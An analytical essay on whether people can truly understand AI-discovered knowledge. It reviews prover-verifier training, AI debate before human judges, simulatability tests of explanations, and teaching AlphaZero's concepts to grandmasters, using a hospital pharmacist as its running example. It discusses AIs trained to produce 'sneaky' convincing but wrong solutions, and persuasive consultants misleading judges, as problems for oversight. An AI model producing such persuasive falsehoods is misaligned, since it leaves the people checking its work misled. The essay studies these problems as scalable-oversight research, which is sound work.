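The researchers then gave solutions to human contractors, who had 45 seconds to judge each one. When the prover was trained only to get answers right, its solutions grew long and eventually became largely unintelligible. Contractors made nearly twice as many errors on these as on less optimised solutions. When the prover was trained against the verifier, contractors judged its helpful solutions about as accurately as the original model's, but its own accuracy improved only half as much. Kirchner and colleagues call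 this loss a legibility tax. Contractors also found the sneaky solutions harder to catch in later rounds, but that result comes from a pilot study whose design flaws the researchers acknowledge.

A correct verdict is somewhat better evidence of understanding here than in the story task, because the researchers asked contractors to judge the solution and not just its last line. But most adults can work out the father's age in a few seconds, so a contractor who got 45 and saw 75 at the bottom of the page could reject the solution without finding the mistake. Kirchner and colleagues also distinguish legibility from an account of how the AI reasoned. A legible solution lets a reader confirm the answer, whatever process produced it, so even a contractor who followed every line might know nothing about the AI's actual reasons.

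For the colleague, the method has two limitations. Training requires the correct answer to every problem from the start, and the verifier can't be too weak. When the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power, training became unstable and produced solutions that were hard to read. The researchers can't rule out that better settings would have fixed this, but they suspect that some verifiers are too limited to verify anything. If the same is true of people, the approach fails where the gap between person and AI is widest.

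### Debates before a less informed judge

Someone who can't check an explanation may still be able to judge between two experts who criticize each other's explanations. In a debate, two AIs argue for different answers and a judge picks one. Proponents hope that lying convincingly is harder than exposing a lie.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested this with stories that the debaters could read but the judges could not. The debaters supported their arguments with verified quotations. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate. Debate also did better than consultancy, in which a single AI argues for an answer that is wrong half the time. Recchia and colleagues recount that judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and so became less accurate.

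A hidden story is an odd kind of handicap, though, because the judge could understand the text if someone gave it to her. The colleague, by contrast, may have all of the patient's laboratory values on her desk and still be unable to see how they are related. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, review the earlier studies and report that where debaters had no such private text, debate didn't consistently do better than letting the judge answer directly.

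Their own experiment also uses no hidden text. It had 507 participants across five conditions, making it one of the largest so far with human judges. The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, an AI model from Anthropic, and they argued about scientific and technological developments unfamiliar to most people. The researchers arranged for about half of the participants to begin with a false general belief about their topic. Among participants who judged a claim, read a debate about it and then judged it again, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With consultancy, accuracy stayed roughly the same (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

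This supports debate, but less strongly than the 16-point rise suggests, because the debate group started well below 50% and finished not far above it. If we crudely assume that a judge either knows the answer or tosses a coin, Khan's judges knew it 76% of the time and these judges about 15% of the time. Judges' confidence was some guide to their accuracy. When the researchers pooled judgements from two of the conditions, 61.3% were correct. Of those made with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, 75% were correct, but only 27.6% of judgements were that confident. Debate brought no comparable gain in most settings when weaker AI models replaced the human judges.

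One condition comes close to a comprehension check. After reading a debate, participants answered a question about a different claim on the same topic. For example, they might read a debate about whether American policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only funded exploratory research, then be asked whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. Participants got 58.4% of these questions right, which isn't significantly better than guessing.

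Carro and colleagues nevertheless suggest that the benefit of debate carries over to related claims, because the figure is close to the 57.6% for claims that participants had seen debated. There are too few data to support this. The uncertainty about the difference runs from about 15 points in one direction to 13 in the other, so the result is consistent with all of the benefit carrying over or none of it. Even a clear success would have been only modest evidence of understanding, because a participant who had learned only that supersonic airliners once existed would pick the commercial flight, even if they couldn't say why the industry failed or what might have saved it.

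### Whether the unknown case resembles the known one

To use any of these methods on a relation that only an AI has found, the hospital has to assume that methods that worked with an answer key will also work without one. Franklin and Collins argued about the same kind of assumption in the case of Weber's gravitational-wave detector. Franklin thinks Weber's critics had good reason to trust their own detectors because they had calibrated them with pulses of known energy. If an instrument detects a signal you put there, you have some reason to trust it when it detects nothing.

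Collins answers that calibration uses a surrogate. An electrical pulse stands in for a gravitational wave, and the test depends on the assumption that both affect the bar in nearly the same way. Nobody could check that assumption in 1972 by comparing the pulse with a detected wave. *Experimenter's regress argument, empiricism, and the calibration of the Large Hadron Collider* (Perovic, 2017) describes how Collins and Franklin disagree. For Collins, calibration alone can't validate the results, and an agreement from outside the experiment has to break the circle. Franklin thinks physicists can use calibration to validate how an instrument produces its results, independently of how anyone interprets them.

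Franklin's side of the argument is strong in the pharmacist's case. The colleague's questions are her instrument, and drug interactions that specialists understand are her known signals. If she passes people who have only memorised an explanation of a known interaction, she has good reason to distrust those questions on an unknown one. Trials with a hidden answer key are therefore good at exposing bad checks. Approval from an evaluator with only three minutes to spare failed as a check in such a trial.

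Success is harder to carry over, and here Collins has the better of it. Physicists in 1972 at least had a theory of what a gravitational wave would do to a metal bar, and this gave them a reason to think that a pulse was a fair substitute. Nobody has a comparable theory of how an undiscovered medical relation resembles the ones in textbooks. There are also specific reasons to expect differences:

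- In the experiments, people brought relevant knowledge of their own, and this may explain much of the early success with sandwiching. They would have less of it on a subject that no human has studied.
- The researchers knew that one of the two options was right. With a new relation, both debaters could be wrong.
- A subject has an answer key because some human managed to learn it. An AI's discovery may be harder for people to learn than anything in the trials.
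- With a key, developers can penalise an AI for a convincing falsehood, as the prover-verifier training did in its helpful role. Without one, they may end up rewarding it.

### Evidence that would support the step

It would help to test the check on a series of increasingly hard tasks whose answers experts still know, because success at one level doesn't show how accuracy changes as the tasks get harder. Researchers could widen the gap between the person and the AI a little at a time, predicting the check's accuracy at each new level before looking at the answers. If the predictions kept coming true, it would be reasonable to extend them one level further.

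The trend so far is discouraging. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that in *Scaling* experiments by Engels and colleagues (2025) on four games, debate succeeded most often of the methods tested at a fixed gap in strength, but every method succeeded less often as the supervised system grew stronger. A method that declines can still be useful, and a hospital could plan around a slow, predictable decline. But a score from an easy level overstates what to expect at a hard one.

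Each level should also include Recchia and colleagues' comparison of people who use the method with people who accept whatever the AI tells them. And it should include false explanations that someone has written, or trained an AI to write, to get past the check. Otherwise a high score may only mean that the AI happened to be honest and correct.

The experts' task would also have to change for comprehension checks. In the experiments above, they supplied the right answer to each question. To calibrate the colleague, specialists would have to examine the pharmacists themselves, while the pharmacists had no access to the AI, and compare their own verdicts with hers.

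Imagine that they do this with 100 pharmacists at each of two levels, and that 60 have understood each time. On the easier interactions, the colleague passes 54 of those 60 and 4 of the other 40, so 93% of her passes are deserved. On the harder ones, she again passes 54 of the 60, but also 28 of the 40, because the explanations have become persuasive enough for people to repeat well. Now only 66% of her passes are deserved, hardly better than the 60% she would get by passing everyone. Her pass rate has risen from 58% to 82%, and without the specialists she might think the explanations had improved.

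The closest we can come to testing the check without known answers is to use a question whose answer will be known later. The AI could explain why it predicts that a drug will fail in a clinical trial that is still running. The colleague would examine the pharmacist on the explanation now, and the trial would show in a year or two whether the prediction was right. Nobody would know the answer when she wrote her questions, so no expert's knowledge of it could shape them. But one outcome would test only the prediction. To find out whether the pharmacist had understood the reason for it, specialists would first have to work out that reason from the results and then examine him on it, and by then human experts would understand the reason too.

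Even after a long record of success, an overseer may face a system that has passed all the approved procedures and yet seems to be misbehaving. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) raises this problem for AI systems in general. In the hospital, the colleague might find that her well-tested method passes a pharmacist whose answers about a new relation look absurd to her. Perhaps the method fails here because the case is unlike those it was tried on, or perhaps the answers are right and she can't see why. She can't ask a specialist which it is, as she could in the trials.

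## Asking the person to predict what the AI will do

The trials with hidden answer keys all needed a specialist who knew the answers. The colleague doesn't need one if she asks the pharmacist to predict the AI's advice. She shows him the AI's advice for some patients, along with its explanations. Then she gives him a new patient's chart without the AI's advice and asks for his prediction. She marks his answer by comparing it with the AI's actual advice. If the AI says to halve the dose, "halve" is the right answer, even if that is bad advice.

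Simulatability is how well a person can predict an AI's outputs on new inputs. The colleague can test it even for the relation among laboratory values that no human has worked out. The test puts no patient at risk because the AI can run on old or invented charts.

### Forward and counterfactual simulation

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, described two versions of the test. In forward simulation, a person gets an input and an explanation and predicts the output. In counterfactual simulation, the person also sees the AI's output and says what would have to change in the input to produce a different one. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, changed the second version so that the researchers edit the input and the person predicts what the AI will do with it. Later studies have mostly done the same.

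With a forward question, the pharmacist predicts what the AI will advise for a patient he hasn't seen. With a counterfactual question, he considers a patient for whom the AI advised halving the dose, and predicts what it would have advised if the digoxin level had been low.

A person may predict well without any help from the explanations, so researchers subtract:

gain = accuracy with explanations − accuracy without them

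*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes this in two phases. The predictor first sees the original input, the AI's answer to it and the new input, then sees them again with the explanation added. Because only the explanation differs, the gain in accuracy between phases measures what it contributed. Someone who goes from 60% to 75% has a gain of 15 points. A pharmacist who could already predict the AI perfectly would have a gain of zero, so the colleague needs to look at his final accuracy as well.

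### When the right answer is a good guess

Suppose the AI gives the right advice for 90 of every 100 patients, and the only options are to halve the dose or leave it alone. A pharmacist who always knows the right dose, and assumes that the AI does too, will predict its advice correctly 90% of the time without reading any explanation. He will also score 90% after reading one, so subtracting the first score from the second gives him no credit for understanding the explanation.

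It doesn't deal with a pharmacist who learns some pharmacology from the explanations. Suppose the AI advises the right dose for 90 of 100 patients, and the pharmacist can work out the right dose for 70 of them before seeing the explanations and 90 afterwards. He always predicts that the AI will advise the dose he thinks is right. With two possible doses per patient, his prediction is correct when he and the AI are both right or both wrong. If he makes mistakes at the same rate whether the AI's advice is good or bad, he predicts correctly for 63 + 3 = 66 patients before and 81 + 1 = 82 after. His score rises by 16 points, although he has learned nothing about where the AI goes wrong.

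The remedy is to balance the test so that the AI is right on half of the patients and wrong on the other half. The same pharmacist now matches the AI on 35 + 15 = 50 patients before and 45 + 5 = 50 after. The table compares him with a clerk who knows no pharmacology. The clerk guesses at first, then learns from the explanations that the AI nearly always halves the dose when both drugs are on the chart.

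| Person | Ordinary patients, before and after | Gain | Balanced patients, before and after | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pharmacist who predicts the right dose | 66%, 82% | 16 points | 50%, 50% | 0 |
| Clerk who learned the AI's habit | 50%, 95% | 45 points | 50%, 95% | 45 points |

Hase and Bansal balanced their tests in this way and added other controls. They tested people on different examples from the ones explained, because an explanation often reveals the output it explains. They measured the starting accuracy after people had studied the same examples without explanations. They also required a prediction on every input, so that an explanation covering only a few cases couldn't score well on those alone. In the counterfactual questions, half the edits changed the AI's output, so nobody could succeed by always predicting "no change".

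Balancing right advice against wrong requires an expert again, because somebody has to know the right doses to find patients about whom the AI is wrong. If only the AI has found a relation, the colleague can still balance the edits, since that takes only the AI's outputs, but she can't balance right advice against wrong.

### Early results

Hase and Bansal tested five kinds of explanation on 32 undergraduates, who predicted how neural networks would classify film reviews and people's incomes. Only two kinds clearly improved the students' accuracy in any of the tests. LIME, which lists the features with the most weight in a decision, added 11 percentage points on the income data. A method that shows a similar known case added about 10 points on counterfactual questions. The margins of error were around 10 points, so some of the other methods may have helped too. The students also rated how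 well each explanation showed the AI's reasons, and Hase and Bansal found no sign that higher-rated explanations led to better predictions.

People who can predict an AI's verdicts don't always make good decisions with its advice. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, showed people photographs of meals, and a simulated AI judged whether each was high in fat. It justified its verdict with either photographs of similar meals or a list of ingredients. People asked to predict the verdict scored 64% with either kind of explanation. Other people had to judge the meals themselves with the AI's advice. When that advice was wrong, they answered correctly 63% of the time with the photographs but only 48% with the ingredient lists, which they trusted more. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that the two tasks gave different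 results because people have to study an explanation to predict the AI's verdict, but can skip it when making their own decision. A pharmacist might pass his colleague's test and then stop reading the explanations on a busy ward.

In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) applied the test to language models' explanations of their own answers. In one example, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a BLT (a sandwich with bacon) in Casablanca, because people in Morocco don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect the same answer about pork belly, but GPT-4 answered that pork belly is not hard to find. On yes-or-no questions, the answers people inferred from an explanation matched the model's answers about 80% of the time. There was almost no correlation (about 0.01) between how plausible people found an explanation and how well it let them predict the model's answers,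 so training a model to give explanations that people like may not make its behaviour easier to predict.

### An experiment with explanations of known accuracy

In most such studies, nobody knows exactly how accurate the explanations are. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* solved this problem by simulating the AI. Its 200 participants, all with at least a bachelor's degree, saw curves that the AI sorted into class A or class B. Each curve contained one meaningful bump among random peaks and valleys of similar size. The curve was an A if the bump pointed up and a B if it pointed down. Coloured shading marked the part of the curve on which the AI had based its decision, but participants had to work out for themselves what mattered about that part. The curves didn't represent anything, so prior knowledge didn't help.

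The researchers made the shading less correct by sliding it sideways. They randomly assigned participants to four groups, in which 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of the shaded region covered the bump and the rest covered an irrelevant stretch beside it. Participants predicted the AI's decision on 20 curves, learning the answer after each, and then on 20 more without feedback. Afterwards they described the pattern they thought the AI used.

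| Share of the shading that was correct | Participants | Average accuracy on the last 20 curves | Participants who stated the rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Accuracy was clearly lower at 70% than at 85% or 100%, and dropping to 55% made no meaningful difference. It is unclear whether accuracy was lower at 85% than at 100%, because the results are compatible with both no loss and a loss of almost 15 points.

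With fully correct shading, 23 of the 51 participants correctly predicted at least 16 of the 20 decisions, which someone guessing would do about once in 170 attempts, while many of the others stayed near chance. The average scores don't show this split. In the 70% and 55% groups, nobody got more than 15 right, so worse explanations mainly reduced the number of people who learned to predict the AI's decisions at all.

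Of the 23 good predictors, only 12 could state the rule. Nine described a wrong one and two reported no pattern. Some may have grasped the rule but been unable to put it into words, which is hard with abstract curves. Or they may have learned which shapes under the shading went with which class, without forming a correct idea of how the AI decided. A single written answer isn't enough to tell which. Stating the rule but predicting poorly was rarer when the explanations were good. The nine people mentioned at the start who did this were all in the 85% group. With fully correct shading, 12 of the 14 who stated the rule also predicted well.

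When asked whether they understood how the AI worked, 59% of participants in the fully correct group agreed that they did, as did 40% and 37% in the two groups with the worst shading, whose predictions were barely better than chance. This seems related to the illusion of explanatory depth. With fully correct shading, people's ratings of the explanations correlated weakly to moderately with their prediction accuracy (0.28 to 0.43, depending on the statement they rated). In the other groups the correlation was mostly close to zero. A feeling of understanding was therefore some evidence that a person could predict the AI when the explanation was right, but almost none when it was wrong, and users can't normally tell which kind of explanation they have.

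The experiment had no group without explanations, so it couldn't measure how much explanations improve people's predictions, as Hase and Bansal's study did. The simulated AI was also always right, so the experiment can't distinguish people who predicted the AI's answer from people who solved the task themselves.

### Predicting language models

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, ran the two-phase test on 28 volunteers. The volunteers predicted GPT-4's yes-or-no answers to follow-up questions, first without and then with its explanation of its original answer. Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while average confidence rose from 3.2 to 4.4 on a five-point scale. Hong and Roth conclude that explanations help, but over 700 questions the gain is 14 more correct predictions, which could easily be luck. The volunteers' confidence rose far more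 than that gain would justify. Some changed correct predictions because of a persuasive detail that had no bearing on GPT-4's next answer.

The result also depends on how researchers write the follow-up questions. When a follow-up only changed the strength of a word, such as "all" to "some", volunteers were right 82% of the time before they saw an explanation, which left little room for improvement. When a follow-up overturned an assumption in the original question, for instance by supposing that France had a president instead of a king, volunteers were right 36% of the time without the explanation and 40% with it, both worse than guessing.

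GPT-4 dates from 2023, and explanations may have improved since. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, but it used other AI systems to predict whether a given edit to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. These predictors did no better with tools that read the model's internal activity than with the conversation alone. This is weak evidence about people, because the AI predictors in Hong and Roth's study agreed with the human ones only 60% of the time.

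Yes-or-no answers are also unusually easy to mark. Longer answers are harder, because nobody could predict a whole paragraph word for word. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) argues that an explanation is still useful if it narrows the possibilities, for example to summaries of a news story that mention the opening ceremony of the Olympics. An examiner then has to decide whether the AI's text fits the prediction. It is easy to check whether a summary mentions the opening ceremony, but to check a prediction that the AI "will take proper account of the kidneys", the examiner has to know what taking proper account of them would involve.

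### How rarely researchers test explanations on people

For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched a large database and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 had a title or abstract that matched the team's search terms for human testing. The team read those and found that 128, or 0.7% of the 18,254, had tested an explanation method on people. Suh told MIT Lincoln Laboratory, her employer, that the team had expected 30 or 40%.

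The true share is probably higher. The search terms included phrases such as "user test" and "human evaluation" but not "user study", so the search would have missed a paper with an abstract like that of *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* Suh and colleagues also cite an earlier survey of 300 papers from leading conferences, which found that one in five evaluated its method with users. They point out that even if they had undercounted tenfold, the share would be only 7%.

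Many of the tests they found were poor. Thirteen papers didn't report how many people took part. Some only asked participants whether they thought a method was explainable, yes or no. That measures felt understanding at best, but those papers still count as human testing in the 0.7%.

### What the AI's own answers can settle

The prediction test ends the regress over who checks the answer key. The key is the AI's own output, and nobody has to vouch for that output because the question was what the AI would do. If an AI gives different answers to the same prompt, the key is how often it gives a particular answer. Karvonen and colleagues estimated this rate by sampling 30 responses to each prompt. The examiner can know far less than the AI, so the test also suits chess grandmasters predicting the moves of AlphaZero, which plays better than they do.

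If blood tests have shown that the AI's advice is usually good, the colleague can also judge how often the pharmacist's own doses would be right. Suppose the pharmacist matches the AI's dose for 95% of patients and the AI's dose is right for 90%. He can be wrong only where the AI is wrong or where he differs from it, so his doses would be right for at least 85% of similar patients. That would be worth knowing even if nobody at the hospital could say why the doses work.

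Without the blood tests, his score is no evidence that the AI is right. If the AI wrongly puts the digoxin dose back up the day after the amiodarone stops, a pharmacist passes by predicting that mistake and fails by predicting the correct dose. Explanations can have the same fault. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* notes that when a model has learned a false pattern, an explanation that describes the pattern accurately is still wrong about the task.

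The regress over whether the test is valid also remains. If every patient in the test takes both drugs and has a high digoxin level, the clerk's rule will predict the AI's output as well as a deeper understanding of the AI would. The colleague needs patients for whom the rule and the deeper understanding give different predictions, and to think of them she needs some idea of what else the AI might be using.

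The AI may be using something no expert would suspect. Karvonen and colleagues had Gemma 3, a language model from Google, explain some code, and it misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. When they renamed the function's two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", which doesn't change what the code does, the error appeared in 1 of 30 attempts. Even a programmer who understood the code perfectly would have had no reason to predict that.

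Software can take over part of this search. In Karvonen and colleagues' system, an AI investigator finds an odd behaviour and then tries 5 to 15 edits to the prompt to see which matter, at a cost of one or two dollars per behaviour. It tries only the edits it generates, so the colleague would be relying on it, instead of herself, to come up with useful ones.

She could instead draw charts at random from the hospital's records, which takes no ingenuity. 59 correct predictions in a row would then put his error rate at no more than 5%, but only for patients like those in the records. Doshi-Velez and Kim observe that nobody can list all the situations in which a complex system might fail. If the AI behaves differently with patients who take a drug that goes on sale next year, the colleague can't learn that from 59 correct predictions about this year's patients.

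## Teaching AlphaZero's chess ideas to grandmasters

A pharmacist can learn to predict an AI's advice without learning anything true about drugs. In chess, researchers have tried to teach people more than prediction. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and plays better than any person. If it has ideas about chess that no person has had, nobody could write an exam on them from their own knowledge. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for such ideas, taught them to four of the world's best players and measured whether the players had learned them. A journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, followed in 2025.

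### Finding ideas that have no names

AlphaZero combines a neural network, which estimates which moves in a position are promising and who is likely to win, with a search that follows the promising moves many steps ahead. An earlier study, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, had recovered many familiar chess concepts from the network's internal numbers, although AlphaZero had never seen a human game. But looking for familiar concepts can't reveal new ones, so Schut and colleagues needed a method that didn't start from a list of known concepts.

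Each layer of the network turns a position into a long list of numbers, 16,384 of them in one of the layers the researchers studied. They represented a concept as a direction among these numbers, which is a second list, v, that gives each number a weight. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding up the results gives a score for how strongly the concept is present. If a layer had only three numbers and v were (0, 1, 0), the score would be the second number.

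To find v, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search ranked highest with lines it ranked lower. They required that

v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t) at every step t

where z⁺(t) is the layer's list of numbers t moves into the best line, and z⁻(t) is the same for a worse line. In other words, the concept's score should be higher along the line AlphaZero chose. (A list of zeros would meet this condition as written, so a useful v has to score the better line strictly higher somewhere.) For plans that work by avoiding something, such as the loss of a piece, they reversed the inequality. Of all the lists that met the conditions, they took the one whose weights were smallest in total, which makes most of the weights zero and removes irrelevant information.

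The researchers wanted ideas that AlphaZero had learned late in its training, since early ones were more likely to be simple. So they started from positions in which two strong versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The versions were 75 points apart on the Elo scale used to rate chess players, which means the stronger one should score about 61% against the other.

This produced many candidate concepts, and some were quirks of a single position. To remove these, the researchers tested whether another network could learn each concept. They took a version of AlphaZero from partway through its training that chose the finished version's move in fewer than a fifth of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on the rest. For comparison, they also trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and it improved much less.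 This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.

The researchers next filtered the concepts for novelty. They fed the network positions from grandmasters' games and from AlphaZero's own games, and extracted the main patterns in the internal numbers that each set produced. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's patterns reproduced its vector v more accurately than the human ones did, however many patterns they used. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, leaving fewer than 18 of every 1,000 original candidates.

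The concepts are therefore "novel" only in the sense that AlphaZero's games express them better than human games do, when AlphaZero's network represents both sets of games. A grandmaster might already know such a concept well but rarely get the chance to play it.

The surviving concepts had no names. The researchers roughly describe one as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board, but warn that such labels oversimplify. They admit it may not be clear what the examples of a concept have in common. Because nobody had a correct explanation of a concept, the researchers couldn't check a grandmaster's explanation against one.

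### Three phases and four players

The four grandmasters were all current or former world champions. In the first phase, each chose a move in a series of puzzles, which were chess positions. The puzzles illustrated three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. In the second phase, the grandmasters saw the same puzzles with the continuations AlphaZero had calculated. In the third, they solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them which concept a puzzle belonged to, and the researchers divided the puzzles between the first and third phases at random. An answer counted as correct if it agreed with AlphaZero's.

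The preprint gave the scores as percentages, and the journal version added the number of puzzles.

| Grandmaster | Before teaching | After teaching | Change in puzzles solved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 5 more |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) | 3 more |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 2 more |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (44% in the preprint) | 1 more |

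The last row contains a small discrepancy. Seven of 15 is 47%, but the preprint gives 44%, which fits 7 of 16. The journal version still gives the improvement as 6 points, which also fits a total of 16. With either total, the fourth grandmaster improved by one puzzle.

All four world champions improved, but as a group they still missed AlphaZero's move more than half the time. Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the teaching and 24 of 51 after it, and none of them individually reached 70%.

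The numbers are also too small to conclude much about any one player. In the most striking result, all five of the first grandmaster's correct answers came in the last phase, which would happen about 2% of the time if they had fallen at random among his 24 puzzles. The other gains could easily be luck.

Across the 13 concepts, scores rose on eight, stayed level on three and fell on two. If rises and falls were equally likely, at least eight of the ten changes would be rises about 5% of the time. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error (a measure of the uncertainty in an average) of 0.12. That standard error looks too small. For eight rises, three ties and two falls that add up to 11 puzzles, the usual formula gives at least 0.32, whatever the size of each change. With a standard error of 0.32, the true average gain could plausibly be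 from about 0.2 to 1.5 puzzles. Even this range assumes that the 13 concepts are independent, though only four people supplied the results.

The journal version presents the study only as a proof of concept and calls for a larger one. That seems right, because the results are encouraging evidence that people can learn something from AlphaZero's internal concepts, but weak evidence about how much they can learn.

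### What a control group would have added

Even if the improvement is real, it may not come from learning the concepts. The puzzles in the third phase may have been easier by chance. Or the grandmasters may have noticed that AlphaZero's solutions tended to be strange, and started looking for strange moves.

Schut and colleagues raise both possibilities. They think the second is less of a concern because such strong players routinely search for non-obvious ideas anyway. That is reasonable, but one of these players had just missed 12 non-obvious ideas in a row, so a general change of attitude could still have helped somewhat.

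A control group would have distinguished between these explanations. In the second phase, its members would have studied AlphaZero's solutions to random positions from its games, then solved the same final puzzles as the other grandmasters. If they had improved just as much, the particular concepts would not explain the improvement. The researchers made this comparison for the network they trained, but not for the grandmasters.

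There are practical reasons for this, since the world has few chess champions and each puzzle takes them a long time. But the comparison doesn't need more people. Each grandmaster could have studied solutions for two of four concepts and then taken the final test on all four. A general readiness to play strange moves would raise the scores on all four, whereas learning a concept should help mainly with that concept. To control for differences in difficulty, the researchers could have swapped the first-phase and third-phase puzzles for some players. However, splitting 16 puzzles leaves only eight for the studied concepts and eight for the others, so the difference would have to be very large to show up.

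### The right move for the wrong reason

A puzzle score records a move, and one of the paper's examples shows how much reasoning can be behind one. The grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero moved the bishop two squares further along the same diagonal, provoked Black into pushing a pawn to chase it away, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The resulting position was almost the same, except that Black's pawn had advanced and Black's king was less safe. A few moves later, AlphaZero could give up its queen for a bishop and a knight, normally a bad trade, and come out ahead, whereas the same sacrifice would have lost without the pawn move.

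A player could easily move the bishop to the square AlphaZero chose for an ordinary reason, such as attacking a knight, and never think of the queen sacrifice. In the preprint, Schut and colleagues report cases in which a grandmaster found the right move but missed the idea behind it. Scoring by moves alone would credit these players with understanding they didn't have.

The score can also be too low. The preprint describes what it calls overthinking, where players named AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose a different one. They may have seen the idea and then rejected it, or they may have listed the move as one of several candidates without seeing why it was best. The score is zero in both cases. Each phase has 12 puzzles, so one such answer changes a player's result by about 8 percentage points, more than the fourth grandmaster's reported improvement.

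The researchers asked the players to write down their reasoning, and according to the preprint, a right move with wrong reasoning counted as incorrect. This makes the test more valid, but it also changes who can mark it. Anyone can check whether two moves are the same, but to judge whether a world champion's comment captures AlphaZero's idea, the marker has to know the idea. AlphaZero supplies only moves and numerical estimates, so the marker has to work out the idea from those, which is the same task the grandmasters were struggling with.

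### Two answer keys

The study marked a player's answer correct if it matched the move AlphaZero chose. Like any test of simulatability, this measures whether a player can predict AlphaZero. To conclude that the players learned something about chess, we also have to know that AlphaZero's moves are good.

In chess, answers can also be checked by playing on. In one of the preprint's examples, a grandmaster disputed AlphaZero's choice of a move that led to a draw. In a school exam the marker's opinion would settle such a dispute, but in chess the two sides can play on from the disputed position and see the result. Schut and colleagues used a version of this to check AlphaZero's estimates of which side stood better, by having it play the positions out against itself.

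A win at chess is an unusually good stopping point for the regress, and Weber's critics had nothing similar. The rules define a win, so anyone who knows them can recognise one without understanding how it came about. A computer can also replay the same position thousands of times, and a bad move hurts nobody.

Self-play doesn't establish whether a move is good for a human. In another of the paper's puzzles, most players would capture a pawn with a rook and continue their attack on Black's king. AlphaZero instead pulls its queen back and slowly regroups on the other side of the board, which is the only plan that keeps its advantage. A person who found the queen move but not the plan behind it might do worse than one who took the pawn.

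A more demanding test would have the grandmaster play on alone from the puzzle position against a strong opponent. The result would then depend on the whole plan, not just its first move, and nobody would need to interpret the player's comments.

A person can't play thousands of games to test whether the lessons worked, as computers can to check AlphaZero's moves. Suppose the lessons were worth 10 Elo points to a grandmaster, a useful gain at that level. Against equally strong opponents, the expected score would rise from 50% to 51.4%. If half the games were draws, it would take about 2,300 games to shrink the margin of error to the size of that gain. Starting from positions that call for the concept being taught would reduce the number, because every game would then involve it, but game results would still be a much easier way to check AlphaZero than the grandmaster.

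### When results are slow, rare or dangerous

Schut and colleagues chose chess partly because it is easier to confirm that an idea works in chess than at the frontiers of science or medicine. For example, the hospital's AI might advise digoxin doses meant to protect patients' hearts over ten years. By the time anyone knew whether the doses had worked, the pharmacist might have retired and the hospital would have replaced the AI several times.

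Rare outcomes take many cases to measure. To be confident that a misunderstanding kills fewer than one patient in 10,000, the hospital would need to see about 30,000 patients without such a death. Where mistakes are dangerous, as in the hospital, it may also be unacceptable to let people act on a doubtful understanding just to see the results.

The usual solution is to measure something available sooner, such as the level of digoxin in the blood. This works because pharmacologists already know how that level relates to harm. If the AI has found a relation they don't know, it might recommend a level that is too low by textbook standards, because something else matters more for this patient. The blood test would then count against the pharmacist who had understood the AI's explanation. To decide whether to trust the test or the AI, the colleague would need the long-term results that the test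 was meant to replace.

Simulation has a similar weakness, since a simulated patient responds to drugs only in the ways its programmers knew about. This problem doesn't arise in chess, because a simulated chess game is a real chess game.

Someone also has to decide what counts as a good result. Chess players agree that checkmate wins, but two doctors who agree on every fact might still disagree about whether an extra year of life is worth constant nausea.

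### Learning from an AI in conversation

The grandmasters had to learn from examples alone. They couldn't ask AlphaZero why it had rejected their moves, though Schut and colleagues suggest letting players try moves and see its replies in future. Language models make a fuller conversation possible. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose "agentic interpretability", in which an AI actively helps people understand it over many exchanges, keeping track of what each person knows and where they are confused. Been Kim also worked on the AlphaZero study, and one application imagined in the 2025 paper is a version of AlphaZero that could tutor a chess player through questions and puzzles chosen for that player.

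Such a tutor would need words for ideas that people don't have. Kim and colleagues point to work on adding new words to a language model's vocabulary, each standing for one of the model's concepts. A word for the model's concept of a good answer, for example, might mean something slightly different from "good". A person could then ask the model about the word.

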